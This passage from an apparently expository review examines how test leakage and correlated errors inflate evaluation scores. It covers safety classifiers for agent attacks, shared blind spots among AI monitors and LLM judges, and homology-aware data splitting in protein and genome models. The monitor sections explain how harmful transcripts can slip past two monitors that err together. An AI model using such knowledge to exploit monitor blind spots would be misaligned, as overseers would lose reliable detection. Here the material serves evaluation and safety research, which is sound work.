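| AgentDoG, F1 | 84.76 | 84.67 |
| SingGuard, attacks caught | 98.6% | 97.6% |
| AgentDoG, attacks caught | 90.1% | 99.5% |
| SingGuard, false alarms | 4% | 33% |
| AgentDoG, false alarms | 20% | 73% |

SingGuard's F1 was 5.7 points lower on the outside test than on its own test, while AgentDoG's barely changed. The gap of about 5.6 points is not a reliable estimate of inflation on SingGuard's own test, because attacks make up 46% of that test and 67% of the outside one, and a larger share of attacks raises F1 by itself. A classifier that flagged everything would score 63 on SingGuard's test and 81 on the outside test. Both classifiers raised far more false alarms on the outside test, so its harmless items are harder in general. AgentDoG caught more attacks there and SingGuard caught slightly fewer, which is consistent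 with some inflation. But the outside test also has different kinds of attack and different formats, so the generators may have little to do with the difference.

The comparison would also miss any leakage through the labels, because seven models voted on the labels for both tests. Three were Qwen models, like the classifier's base model, and two of those had also labelled or checked the classifier's training data.

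### How a stricter holdout changes the score

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) audits detectors that check text against written rules such as privacy law, and shows how much a score can depend on what the researchers hold out. The researchers built a simple probe from the difference between a model's average activations on acceptable and unacceptable texts. They used eleven datasets, four about regulation and professional rules and seven about general safety.

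| What the probe's examples included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Examples from the test dataset | 0.849 |
| The other ten datasets | 0.728 |
| Only datasets from the other group | 0.55 and 0.48 |

The audit's two "families" are groups of datasets, not models, so the result doesn't measure the effect of a generator's lineage. It does show that the same detector can appear anywhere from good to useless depending on how much the test data differs from its training examples.

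Much of the score may come from wording. A classifier that only counted words also averaged 0.728 with one dataset held out. On the DynaBench benchmark, a word-counting classifier trained on part of the test set had an F1 of 0.88 on the rest. When it was trained on the benchmark's separate training set instead, its F1 was between 0.51 and 0.61, close to chance, so the revealing words were specific to how the test set was built. The probe didn't need the rules either, since its AUROC on the main compliance dataset was 0.952 with the correct rule in the text and 0.955 with no rule.

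Holding out a single dataset can also leave a closely related dataset in the training data. Holding out BeaverTails, a safety dataset, did not lower the probe's score on it, which was 0.820 with the dataset held out and 0.810 with its examples included. The ten remaining datasets included PKU-SafeRLHF, which the same research group built, and a probe made from that dataset alone scored 0.848 on BeaverTails. A monitor test that held out transcripts by Qwen2.5 but kept those by Qwen3 in the training data could have the same problem.

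## Shared errors within and across model families

A developer who suspects that a monitor is too closely related to the models that generated its test transcripts can add a second monitor from another family and pass a transcript only if both rate it harmless. The second monitor helps when it catches harmful transcripts that the first one misses. If both miss the same ones, their agreement only makes the developer more confident in the wrong rating.

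Using an evaluator from a different family may remove favouritism or inflation that comes from lineage, but some mistakes are common to models from every family. These mistakes don't count as inflation, because unrelated evaluators make them too. They still limit how much another evaluator can help, especially when there is no independent answer key and developers treat agreement between models as evidence that an answer is right.

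### False agreement

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) defines false agreement as two evaluators accepting the same false claim. For the two monitors, the false claim would be that a harmful transcript is harmless.

The rate of false agreement depends on each evaluator's error rate and on the correlation between their errors. Give an evaluator a 1 for each false claim it accepts and a 0 for each one it rejects. The averages are the error rates, p₁ and p₂, and the standard deviations are √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). The product of the two evaluators' marks is 1 only when both accept the claim, so the average product is the false-agreement rate, FA. The covariance of the marks is therefore FA − p₁p₂. It also equals the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations, which gives

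FA = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Here are three examples:

| Error rate of each evaluator | Correlation of errors | False agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 15% | 0.36 | 6.8% |

Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement by 1.6 percentage points, whereas cutting both error rates from 20% to 15% reduces it by 3 points. Using a weaker evaluator from another family can even increase false agreement. If its error rate were 30% and the correlation 0.26, false agreement with the 20% evaluator would be 10.8%, higher than for two evaluators from the same family with 20% error rates.

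### Pairs within and across families

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J families. The models judged claims from five datasets, which covered simple facts, common misconceptions, questions about a passage, inferences from one text to another, and the sentiment of film reviews. This gave 498 combinations of model pair and dataset.

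The researchers obtained each model's verdict from its yes-or-no answer and from two kinds of probe. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the model's average activations on true and false claims. A logistic probe fits a logistic regression to the same activations. They compared families using the probes:

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
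| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

On both probes, errors were less correlated between models from different families, but false agreement was lower on only one probe. Individual results ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the families of two models are a weak predictor of how many errors they share.

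The comparison is slightly biased against mixed pairs because the study included only one GPT-J model and one OLMo model, which were less accurate than average and could appear only in mixed pairs. Without them, false agreement for logistic probes was 8.4% both within and across families. For mass-mean probes, it was still higher within families (9.8%) than across them (8.9%). Among models of similar size, the drops in correlation and false agreement were not statistically significant, although only 72 combinations remained. Any average benefit from changing families in this study is therefore around one percentage point at most.

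Accuracy made a larger difference. Replacing the models' yes-or-no answers with mass-mean probes cut false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%, with thresholds set so that both methods accepted equally many claims. Nearly all of the improvement came from the first term of the formula, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the correlation term fell from 4.0% to 3.7%. The comparison was not controlled, because only the probes were trained on labelled examples.

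The models judged fixed claims, not each other's outputs. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may correlate more when models judge each other's outputs. A model is likely to find its own false statements plausible, and a related model may find them plausible for the same reason. Switching model families could therefore help more with judging outputs than it did here.

### The consistency floor

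Measuring false agreement requires knowing which claims are false. To find some shared errors without labels, Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72", so that exactly one of the two was true. If two models each accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, whichever it is. The share of pairs in which this happens is the consistency floor, and false agreement can't be lower than that.

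Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim. False agreement is 10% and the consistency floor is 6%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model rejected the true claim, so the floor doesn't count them. When both models reject it, their answers are consistent and look like two correct answers. More unlabelled data can't separate the two cases without further assumptions.

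The share of false agreement that the floor captures depends on the evaluators. For yes-or-no answers, it was 71% to 98%, depending on the dataset, partly because the models were biased towards "yes" and so often accepted both claims. After the researchers adjusted the thresholds to remove this bias, the share was 30% to 78%. For the probes, it was 5% to 77%. A low floor does not prove that shared errors are rare, because evaluators that never contradict themselves have a floor of zero no matter how often they are wrong together. The method also needs valid pairs, because if both claims in a pair were true, two models that correctly accepted them would raise the floor.

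The researchers also used labels to train a classifier to pick out the false agreements among claims that both probes had accepted. For mass-mean probes, its AUROC was 0.82 on the dataset it was trained on, but only about 0.64 on new datasets. Activations from one model worked as well as activations from both, so the second model added little, even for finding errors the two shared.

### What predicts shared errors

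Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied models' answers on a larger scale, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's with 349 models and HELM with 71. On HELM, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had been choosing among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

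They then used regression to estimate how much each factor added to this agreement rate, in percentage points:

| Factor | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same architecture | +7.6 | not available |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

On HELM, two accurate models from different companies therefore tend to share more wrong answers than two average models from the same company. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company or architecture mattered more for shared errors than accuracy did. Shared architecture there probably also indicates a shared base model, because many open models are fine-tuned from a few base models.

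Models from different companies can also be closely linked. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

Flawed questions may explain some of the similarity among accurate models, which Goel and colleagues also found with CAPA. As models improve, questions with mistaken answer keys make up a larger share of those they still get "wrong", and two models that give the correct answer to such a question appear to share an error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) describes a question from a graduate-level science test whose answer key lists B, although every model tested chose D.

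Shared errors also distort scores when a model supplies the answer key. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and marked other models' answers correct if they matched the judge's. This method overrated models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the judge's company, and underrated more accurate ones.

For example, suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a weaker model answers 60 correctly. They are both right on 55 and both wrong on 15, and on 9 of those 15 they choose the same wrong answer. The model gets 55 + 9 = 64 marks, 4 too many, because it gains 9 marks for shared mistakes and loses 5 for questions that it got right and the judge got wrong. Suppose a stronger model answers 90 correctly. It and the judge are both right on 75 and both wrong on 5, with the same wrong answer on 3. It gets 75 + 3 = 78 marks, 12 too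 few, because it gains 3 marks for shared mistakes and loses 15 for questions that it got right and the judge got wrong.

### The effective number of evaluators

Developers often combine several judges, hoping their errors will cancel out. The effective number of evaluators is the number of independent evaluators that would provide as much information as a correlated panel.

Suppose the errors of n evaluators all have variance v, and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

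(nv + n(n − 1)ρv) / n² = v(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For m independent evaluators, the variance would be v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × mean correlation)

The effective number of independent judges in a panel of n is n when their errors are uncorrelated and 1 when they are perfectly correlated. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1 divided by the mean correlation. If that correlation is 0.4, even an unlimited number of judges is equivalent to only 2.5 independent ones.

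*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine judges from seven families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli used the majority label from 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges.

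The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although identifying the best judge requires an answer key.

Family made little difference to the correlations. The two pairs of judges from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 across families. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families and had a correlation of 0.60. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the effective number of judges fell to 1.93. Cutting the panel from nine judges to seven at the same correlation would have lowered it only to 2.09. The rest of the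 drop came from a higher mean correlation, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

The items themselves cause some of the correlation, since annotators disagreed about many of them and Kohli counted every label that differed from the majority as an error. By the same formula, ten randomly drawn human annotations were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on the three datasets, which is still about twice as many as for the nine models.

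### Larger panels

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) checked labels on synthetic product descriptions with a panel of 21 judges, made up of seven models from different families with three prompts each. The mean correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. The overall mean was 0.36, which made the 21 judges equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges.

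Removing the extra correlation within families would hardly change this. If all pairs had a correlation of 0.34, the panel would be equivalent to 21 / (1 + 20 × 0.34) = 2.7 independent members. Only 21 of the 210 pairs are within a family, so they have little influence on the mean. Each of these pairs is also the same model with two different prompts, the closest relationship possible, so the errors of two different models from one family might well be less correlated.

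Repeated answers from a single model can be even more redundant. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), errors in repeated samples from Qwen3 judges had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 on one benchmark. At a correlation of 0.95, five samples are equivalent to only 1.04 independent judges. Taking five votes instead of one from the smallest Qwen3 judge raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

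Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, report mean correlations among 13 open judges of 0.49 on two benchmarks and 0.71 on a third. They conclude that no panel of such judges could be equivalent to more than about 2.0 independent judges on the first two benchmarks, or 1.4 on the third. But these correlations are between the judges' scores, and two flawless judges would have a correlation of 1 without sharing any errors. They also measured the correlation in whether judges came close to the reference score on the same items, which is a better indicator of shared errors. It was between 0.45 and 0.53, which made three judges equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

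The result also depends on what the panel is meant to estimate. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, expanded the panel to 32 judges on samples from the same three datasets as Kohli. When each answer was counted as right or wrong, the panel was worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes, no more than Kohli's nine judges were worth. When the goal was to reproduce how human opinion divided between the labels, the panel did as well as 2.3 to 3.7 randomly drawn human answers.

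They also found that the most accurate judges don't make the best panel. Starting with the five or seven most accurate, they replaced up to two with judges that ranked 15th or lower. The best replacements made the panels more diverse and raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The strong judges they removed were largely redundant. Gains from searching many possible panels often shrink on new items, so the improvement may be smaller in practice.

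### When another family helps

Adding a second family can help even when the effective number of judges is near two. In the study by Scarinci and colleagues, three judges from different families were right 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. The formula predicts an advantage, since three judges are equivalent to 1.8 independent judges at a correlation of 0.34 but only 1.5 at 0.53. The full panel reached 95.2%, about three points more than its best single judge, whereas Kohli's panel barely matched its best judge or did worse.

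The reference labels probably inflate the product panel's score somewhat. When the panel's majority agreed with the original synthetic label, as it did for 89% of items, the researchers accepted that label without human review. Errors that the panel shared with the label generator could therefore remain in the answer key and count as correct. An expert who checked 400 of the accepted labels disagreed with 3% of them.

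Unanimous verdicts are more reliable on some tasks than on others. The expert found no errors in 100 product labels that all 21 judges had agreed on. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different families were never unanimously wrong on 530 mathematics problems, but were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions. Two of those six turned out not to be genuine shared errors. In the other four, the models had all relied on the same mistaken convention or rule of thumb. Kohli's nine judges were wrong on 9.1% of the items they all agreed on, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

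Disagreement can still help find errors. When Kohli's judges were not unanimous, the majority was wrong 37% of the time, about four times as often as when they all agreed. Gorbett and Jana (2026) found in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* that a second model of similar size from another family tends to assign low probability to a model's wrong answers. But this works only if the second model can judge the answers well enough. In one test where the two models were almost equally accurate, the signal had an AUROC of only 0.42, worse than chance.

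## How biology splits benchmarks by ancestry

Relatedness also affects tests in biology, where researchers train models to predict what a protein or gene does. Many sequences in their data share an ancestor, so a model can do well on a test by recognising relatives of its training examples. Biologists have developed ways to measure how similar sequences are and to keep relatives together in either the training set or the test set.

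### Why relatives make a test easier

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Amino acids come in 20 common kinds, so biologists can write a protein as a string of letters. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does, including which molecules it binds.

When cells copy a gene, they sometimes make a mistake that swaps, adds or removes a letter in the protein. Changes that ruin an important protein tend to disappear because organisms that carry them leave fewer descendants, but changes that preserve its shape and function can accumulate. After millions of years, two proteins with a common ancestor may have mostly different letters but still fold alike and do similar work. Biologists use the word "homology" for similarity that comes from common ancestry.

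Suppose a model has to predict where in the cell a protein works, and the dataset contains five related proteins that all work in the cell membrane. A random split gives each protein an 80% chance of landing in the training set. If one of the five lands in the test set, the chance that its four relatives all do too is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so the model has almost always trained on a relative whose answer it can copy. It can get the test protein right without learning what keeps proteins in membranes, and then fail on a protein from a new family.

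*Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL* (Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina, 2025) describes an even simpler shortcut in models that predict whether a mutation is harmful. If the training data includes other mutations of the same protein as a test mutation, a model can ignore the test mutation itself and give the most common answer for that protein. The model can get an excellent test score this way, but it will be wrong about every harmless mutation in a protein whose known mutations are mostly harmful.

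### Sequence identity

The usual measure of similarity is sequence identity. A program lines up two sequences, inserting gaps where one has extra letters, and calculates the share of positions that match. For example, MKTLLVAG and MKSLLAG line up like this:

- M K T L L V A G
- M K S L L – A G

Six of the eight positions match, so the identity is 75%. Some programs divide by the length of the shorter sequence instead, which gives 6/7, or 86%. A threshold of 50% can therefore mean different things in different programs.

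To find out how close a test item is to the training data, Lavertu, Corbeil and Germain (2026), in *QMAP*, use its maximum identity, which is its identity to the most similar training sequence:

max_id(i) = max Id(i, j) over all training sequences j

If a test protein has sequence identities of 30%, 45% and 92% to three training proteins, its maximum identity is 92%. The average, 56%, would hide the close relative.

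QMAP is a benchmark for models that predict the potency and toxicity of antimicrobial peptides, which are short protein chains that kill bacteria or stop their growth. When the researchers split their peptide data at random, the median sequence identity between a test peptide and its closest training peptide was 90%. At least a tenth of the test peptides had the same sequence as a training peptide, partly because the database lists some peptides several times with different chemical modifications at the ends. A homology-aware split that limited identity between test and training peptides to 60% lowered the median to 50%.

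### Splitting six sequences

Suppose a dataset has six sequences, A to F. Five pairs have an identity of at least 50%:

| Pair | Identity |
|---|---|
| A and B | 80% |
| B and C | 60% |
| C and D | 75% |
| D and E | 55% |
| E and F | 70% |

All other pairs are below 50%. The goal is to put two sequences in the test set without separating any pair at or above 50%.

CD-HIT and MMseqs2 are widely used programs that group similar sequences into clusters. In a simplified version of their approach, the program goes through the sequences in order and compares each one with the representatives of the existing clusters. A becomes the first representative, and B joins its cluster. C is too different from A, so it starts a second cluster, which D joins. E starts a third, which F joins. If the cluster of E and F becomes the test set, no cluster is split between the training and test sets, but D and E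 are still 55% identical. The program never compared them because D is not a representative.

*SpanSeq* (Ferrer Florensa, Almagro Armenteros and colleagues, 2024) explains that this kind of clustering is suited to shrinking a dataset rather than splitting it. If a researcher keeps only the representatives A, C and E, no two remaining sequences reach 50% and any split is clean, but half the data is lost.

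Another approach links every pair of sequences at or above the threshold and keeps all connected sequences together. This guarantees a clean split if the resulting network has several separate parts. But here the links form a chain from A to F, so all six would have to be on the same side.

GraphPart breaks such chains by moving sequences between sets, or removing them, until no pair above the threshold crosses the boundary. In this example, removing D, one of the six sequences, is enough. A, B and C remain for training, E and F are the test set, and every pair across the boundary is below 50%.

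DataSAIL, the program by Joeres and colleagues, keeps all six and looks for the split with the least total similarity across the boundary:

L = Σ sim(x, x′) over all pairs x and x′ in different sets

If pairs below 50% count as zero, for simplicity, a test set of E and F gives L = 0.55, from the pair D and E. A test set of A and B would give 0.60, and C and D would give 0.60 + 0.55 = 1.15. No other two sequences give a lower L than E and F, so DataSAIL would choose them, even though this separates D from E. It minimises the total leakage but doesn't limit how similar any one pair can be.

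### Splitting large datasets

There are only 15 ways to choose two test sequences out of six, but about 10²⁹ ways to divide 100 sequences into two equal halves. Joeres and colleagues prove that finding the best split is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a practical amount of time. Their proof uses the problem of cutting a network into equal parts while breaking as few links as possible, which was already known to be NP-hard. If each linked pair has a similarity of 1 and every other pair 0, minimising L also solves the network problem, so a fast exact method for splitting data would solve it quickly too.

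DataSAIL gets around this by first grouping the data into a fixed number of clusters, then using a standard optimisation program to assign whole clusters to the training and test sets. A good split needs few clusters, though it may not be the best possible one. On Tox21, a dataset on small-molecule toxicity, about 50 clusters worked well, and more than 150 brought no further improvement.

Densely connected data causes a different problem for strict-threshold methods. When Lavertu, Corbeil and Germain ran GraphPart on their peptide data, it left the test set empty. So they divided the network into communities, which are groups with many links inside them and few to the outside, and randomly assigned each whole community to the training or test set. They then removed every training peptide still linked to a test peptide. In the six-sequence example, this gives the same result as removing D.

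Comparing every pair is also slow, because a million sequences make about 500 billion pairs. *Refnd* (Lavertu, Côté and colleagues, 2026) uses a faster search method that finds each sequence's likely neighbours without checking every pair, but it will miss a few pairs above the threshold.

### Genomes

Researchers who train models on DNA often hold out whole chromosomes for testing. This keeps neighbouring stretches of DNA together, but it doesn't always keep related sequences together. Genomes have duplicated many of their segments during evolution, and the copies can end up on different chromosomes. A model may therefore have been trained on a near-copy of a test sequence.

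Rafi, Kiyota and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and avoiding homology-based data leakage in genome-trained sequence models*, tested models that predict human gene activity from DNA. The models' performance on a test sequence varied with its similarity to the training data. The researchers point out that even a completely overfitted model that has learned nothing about how cells control their genes can predict the activity of a sequence that closely resembles one it has memorised.

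The program hashFrag uses a search tool called BLAST to find pairs of sequences with similar stretches, and keeps the pairs whose alignment score passes a threshold. It can then create a new split, remove test sequences that have relatives in the training data, or sort the test set by similarity so that researchers can compare scores at each level. The last two options work with a model that has already finished training. However, removing test sequences leaves only those without close relatives in the training data, and these may be unusual in other ways too.

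### How much scores fall

The *Refnd* experiment shows the effect of the split itself. Lavertu, Côté and colleagues used 11,059 peptides and a pretrained protein language model, which learns from protein sequences much as a text model learns from writing. It turned each peptide into a list of numbers, from which a linear model and a small neural network learned to predict potency against the bacterium *E. coli*. All three splits had the same number of training examples, and the researchers repeated the experiment ten times. These are the average correlations between predicted and measured potency:

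| Split | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.664 |
| MMseqs2 clusters, 50% threshold | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Refnd, 50% threshold | 0.516 | 0.505 |

The clusters removed only part of the inflation, because many test peptides still had training relatives above the threshold. The neural network was clearly ahead with the random split but slightly behind with the strictest one. A developer who relied on the random split would have chosen the neural network for an advantage that doesn't extend to new peptide families.

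The researchers also sorted the test peptides from one random split by their maximum identity to any training peptide. The neural network's correlation was 0.729 for the 1,494 test peptides that were at least 80% identical to a training peptide, and 0.498 for the 231 that were no more than 50% identical to any.

The 231 peptides without relatives may be harder to predict because they are unusual. The strict split avoids this problem by testing whole communities of ordinary peptides, but it also gives the model fewer families to learn from, which may make the model itself worse. The two approaches still give almost the same result for peptides without close relatives, 0.498 and 0.505. The simplest explanation is that neither problem matters much here and that the missing relatives cause most of the drop.

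The most dramatic results concern models that use two proteins' sequences to predict whether they interact. Many of these models had performed extremely well on random splits. As Joeres and colleagues report, Bernett, Blumenthal and List (2024) found that performance often fell close to chance on pairs of proteins with little homology to the training data. The models had mostly memorised their training proteins and learned little about what makes two proteins bind.

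Leakage can also affect how developers build a model. Ferrer Florensa and colleagues retrained DeepLoc, which predicts where in the cell a protein works, on 19,171 proteins. They used the same procedure with several splits, including one that deliberately spread related proteins across the sets. For each split, they trained the model four times and recorded its best score on the validation set, which developers use to choose settings and decide when to stop training. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

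| How the researchers treated relatives | Best validation scores | Passes through the training data before the best score |
|---|---|---|
| Spread across the sets on purpose | 0.72–0.75 | 253–762 |
| Split at random | 0.64–0.69 | 193–780 |
| Kept together | 0.60–0.64 | 67–186 |

Developers often stop training when the validation score stops improving. If the validation set contains relatives of the training proteins, memorising the training data keeps the score high, so training continues too long. On a separate test set without relatives, models developed with random splits did slightly worse than those developed with clean splits, but the difference was too small to be conclusive. Rafi and colleagues similarly found that cleaner splits can improve a model as well as the estimate of its performance.

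### Small and inconsistent effects

Some scores barely change when researchers remove relatives. Jin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Training PBertKla on an Integrated Multi-Source Dataset with a Machine-Learning Layer*, trained a model to predict lactylation, a chemical change in which a cell attaches lactate to the amino acid lysine. The model reads a window of up to 45 amino acids with the lysine in the middle. The researchers retrained it with three stricter splits:

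| What the split kept apart | AUROC | Drop from random split |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random) | 0.9126 | – |
| Windows from the same protein | 0.8974 | 1.5 points |
| CD-HIT clusters at 40% identity | 0.9064 | 0.6 points |
| Data from the same study | 0.9034 (average) | 0.9 points |

The smallest drop may be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the random split's score runs from 0.9051 to 0.9196. The effect may be small because recognising a protein doesn't determine the answer when only some of its lysines carry the modification.

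However, the homology result may understate the effect. Jin and colleagues checked that no cluster appeared in both the training and test sets, and concluded that no training window was more than 40% identical to a test window. But sequences in different clusters can still exceed the identity threshold, as the six-sequence example shows. The other two splits don't depend on CD-HIT, and their drops were small too, so leakage probably isn't a major problem for this model.

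In *mRNABench*, Shi, Dalal and colleagues (2025) tested models of messenger RNA, the copy of a gene that a cell reads to build a protein. They compared random splits with three alternatives on 59 prediction tasks. One held out chromosomes, another grouped sequences with similar short patterns of letters, and the third kept related genes together. None consistently lowered scores across the tasks.

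The differences between tasks mostly made biological sense. Scores for predicting which proteins bind to an RNA fell more when the researchers split the data by short patterns than when they split it by related genes, because those proteins typically recognise patterns of four to seven letters, which unrelated genes can share. Scores for predicting a gene's function, or where its protein works, fell more when they separated related genes, which tend to have similar functions. All of the splits had less effect on scores for predicting where the RNA itself ends up. Ancestry is therefore not always the right basis for a split, because the split has to block whatever kind of similarity reveals the answer in a given task.

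### Choosing a threshold

A stricter split isn't always more accurate. Joeres and colleagues warn that if a model's users will mostly give it sequences similar to its training data, a test without such sequences will underestimate the model's performance. They also warn about datasets in which similar items tend to have the same label. Keeping similar items together could then put most of the harmful examples in one set and most of the harmless ones in the other, so the split also has to balance the labels.

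Lavertu, Corbeil and Germain chose their threshold by estimating how much the sequences in real use would differ from their own data. Researchers use potency models to search large collections of peptides, most of which look little like the small training datasets. The team calculated the maximum identity to their data of each peptide in Peptide Atlas, a large database of natural peptides. It was at most 61.5% for 99% of them, so the team set the threshold at 60%.

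This works only if the database resembles what users will search. It also caps similarity without matching its whole range, so the test could still be easier or harder than real use. *Refnd*, a later paper, suggests choosing the threshold so that the distances from test to training data roughly match those from real-use data to training data.

hashFrag's default threshold answers a different question. Its developers shuffled DNA sequences, which destroys any common ancestry, and looked at how well the shuffled sequences still aligned. According to hashFrag's *Creating orthogonal splits* tutorial, this analysis led them to an alignment score of 60. Such a threshold separates probable relatives from chance matches, but it doesn't show whether users will need predictions for sequences without relatives.

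### Interactions have two sides

Splitting is harder when each example is a pair, such as a drug and the protein it binds to. A random split of the pairs leaves most drugs and proteins in both the training and test sets, in different combinations. A model can then learn that a certain drug binds strongly to almost everything, without learning how drugs and proteins fit together. Holding out only the drugs doesn't solve this, because the proteins still appear in both sets.

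To test a model on drug-protein pairs in which both members are new, researchers have to split the drugs and the proteins separately and discard the pairs with one member in each set. This can remove much of the data. Suppose 80% of the drugs and 80% of the proteins go into the training set, and the pairs are spread evenly. Then 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the pairs have both members in the training set, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% have both in the test set, and the other 32% are discarded.

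Joeres and colleagues tried this with LP-PDBBind, a dataset of how strongly 15,477 drugs bind to 12,718 proteins. Every model did substantially worse when both the drug and the protein were unlike those in training than with any other split. Smaller or less varied training data after the split may explain some of this drop, but the ranking of the splits was the same for all the models.

Bernett, Blumenthal and List built their dataset of protein interactions on the same principle. *Addendum* (Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina, 2026), a follow-up to the DataSAIL paper, describes the steps. Bernett's team divided all human proteins into three groups with little similarity between them, and kept an interaction only if both proteins were in the same group. They then removed sequences that were more than 40% similar. For the negative examples, they paired proteins at random in a way that preserved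 how many partners proteins typically have. Otherwise a model could guess that two proteins probably interact because they appear often in the data.

In the *Addendum*, Joeres and colleagues also compared splits that experts had designed for particular datasets with DataSAIL's automatic ones, using a scaled version of L. Lower scores mean less leakage:

| Dataset | Designed split | DataSAIL |
|---|---|---|
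| LP-PDBBind (drugs and proteins) | 0.448 | 0.428 |
| Bernett and colleagues (protein pairs) | 0.364 | 0.047 |
| PINDER (protein pairs) | 0.007 | 0.014 |

DataSAIL had less leakage on two of the three datasets, but the comparison favours it because it was built to minimise total similarity. LP-PDBBind instead limits how similar any protein in the training set can be to one outside it. Many faint resemblances can add up to a higher total than a few near-copies, so the scores alone don't establish which split gives the more realistic test.

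### Similar structures with different sequences

Protein shape changes more slowly than sequence, so two proteins with low sequence identity can still be almost the same for the purpose of a test. *Revealing Data Leakage in Protein Interaction Benchmarks* (2024) measures how often this happens when the task is to predict how two proteins fit together. The researchers drew five samples of about 50,000 interactions from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures, and put 10% of each in a test set. They then compared the interfaces, the surfaces where the two proteins touch, and counted the test interactions with a near-duplicate in the training data.

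| Basis of the split | Test interactions with a near-duplicate in training |
|---|---|
| Individual interactions | 86% |
| Archive entries | 65% |
| Date of the entry | 61% |
| Sequence clusters, 30% identity | 30% |

Even the sequence-based split, with its strict threshold of 30% identity, left almost a third of the test interactions with a near-duplicate. In one example from another dataset, two complexes have proteins that are only 26.5% identical, but their interfaces have nearly the same shape and amino acids. The researchers recommend splitting such data by interface similarity.

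In SKEMPI, a dataset about how mutations affect binding, splitting by individual interactions left 56% of the test interactions with near-duplicates in the training data. The dataset's creators had already used expert knowledge to sort many of the interactions into biological groups, such as antibodies and their targets. Splitting by those groups left no near-duplicates, but most machine learning researchers had overlooked the groups and used simpler splits.

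These percentages give the share of near-duplicates, but they don't show how much those duplicates raise a model's score. The effect could be large for a model that memorises interfaces and small for one that mostly uses other information.

### Relatives that return after the split

A clean split can become contaminated if a later step brings in outside data. Many models that predict a protein's location also take its relatives from a large database as input, because the parts that evolution has preserved are often the important ones. *Developing SCL2205* (2026) reports that adding relatives for only 10% of the training examples after the split was enough to create an overlap of at least 5.2% between the training and test sets.

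Pretraining can have the same effect on a larger scale. A protein language model has usually been trained on a broad sample of all known proteins before a researcher splits the smaller dataset for a specific task. The split separates the labelled examples, but the model may already have learned from the test proteins or their relatives. The peptide and lactylation experiments both used pretrained models, so their strict splits controlled only the second stage of training. Ferrer Florensa and colleagues chose the first version of DeepLoc because the second relies on a pretrained model whose data they couldn't control.

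The problem also affects older tools that prepare a model's input. *Ten quick tips for sequence-based prediction of protein properties using machine learning* advises researchers to check for similar sequences in those tools' training data, as well as in their own training and test sets.

*Evaluating out of distribution generalization of protein language models* isolates the effect of overlap between pretraining data and the test set. The researchers created large training, validation and test sets with no detectable homology between them, and used these sets for both pretraining and the later task of finding and labeling the functional parts of proteins. They varied how much the pretraining data overlapped with the test set, but kept the model's design, the amount of computation and the later training the same. More overlap substantially increased the share of functional parts that the model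 found in the test proteins, but hardly changed its performance on the validation set.

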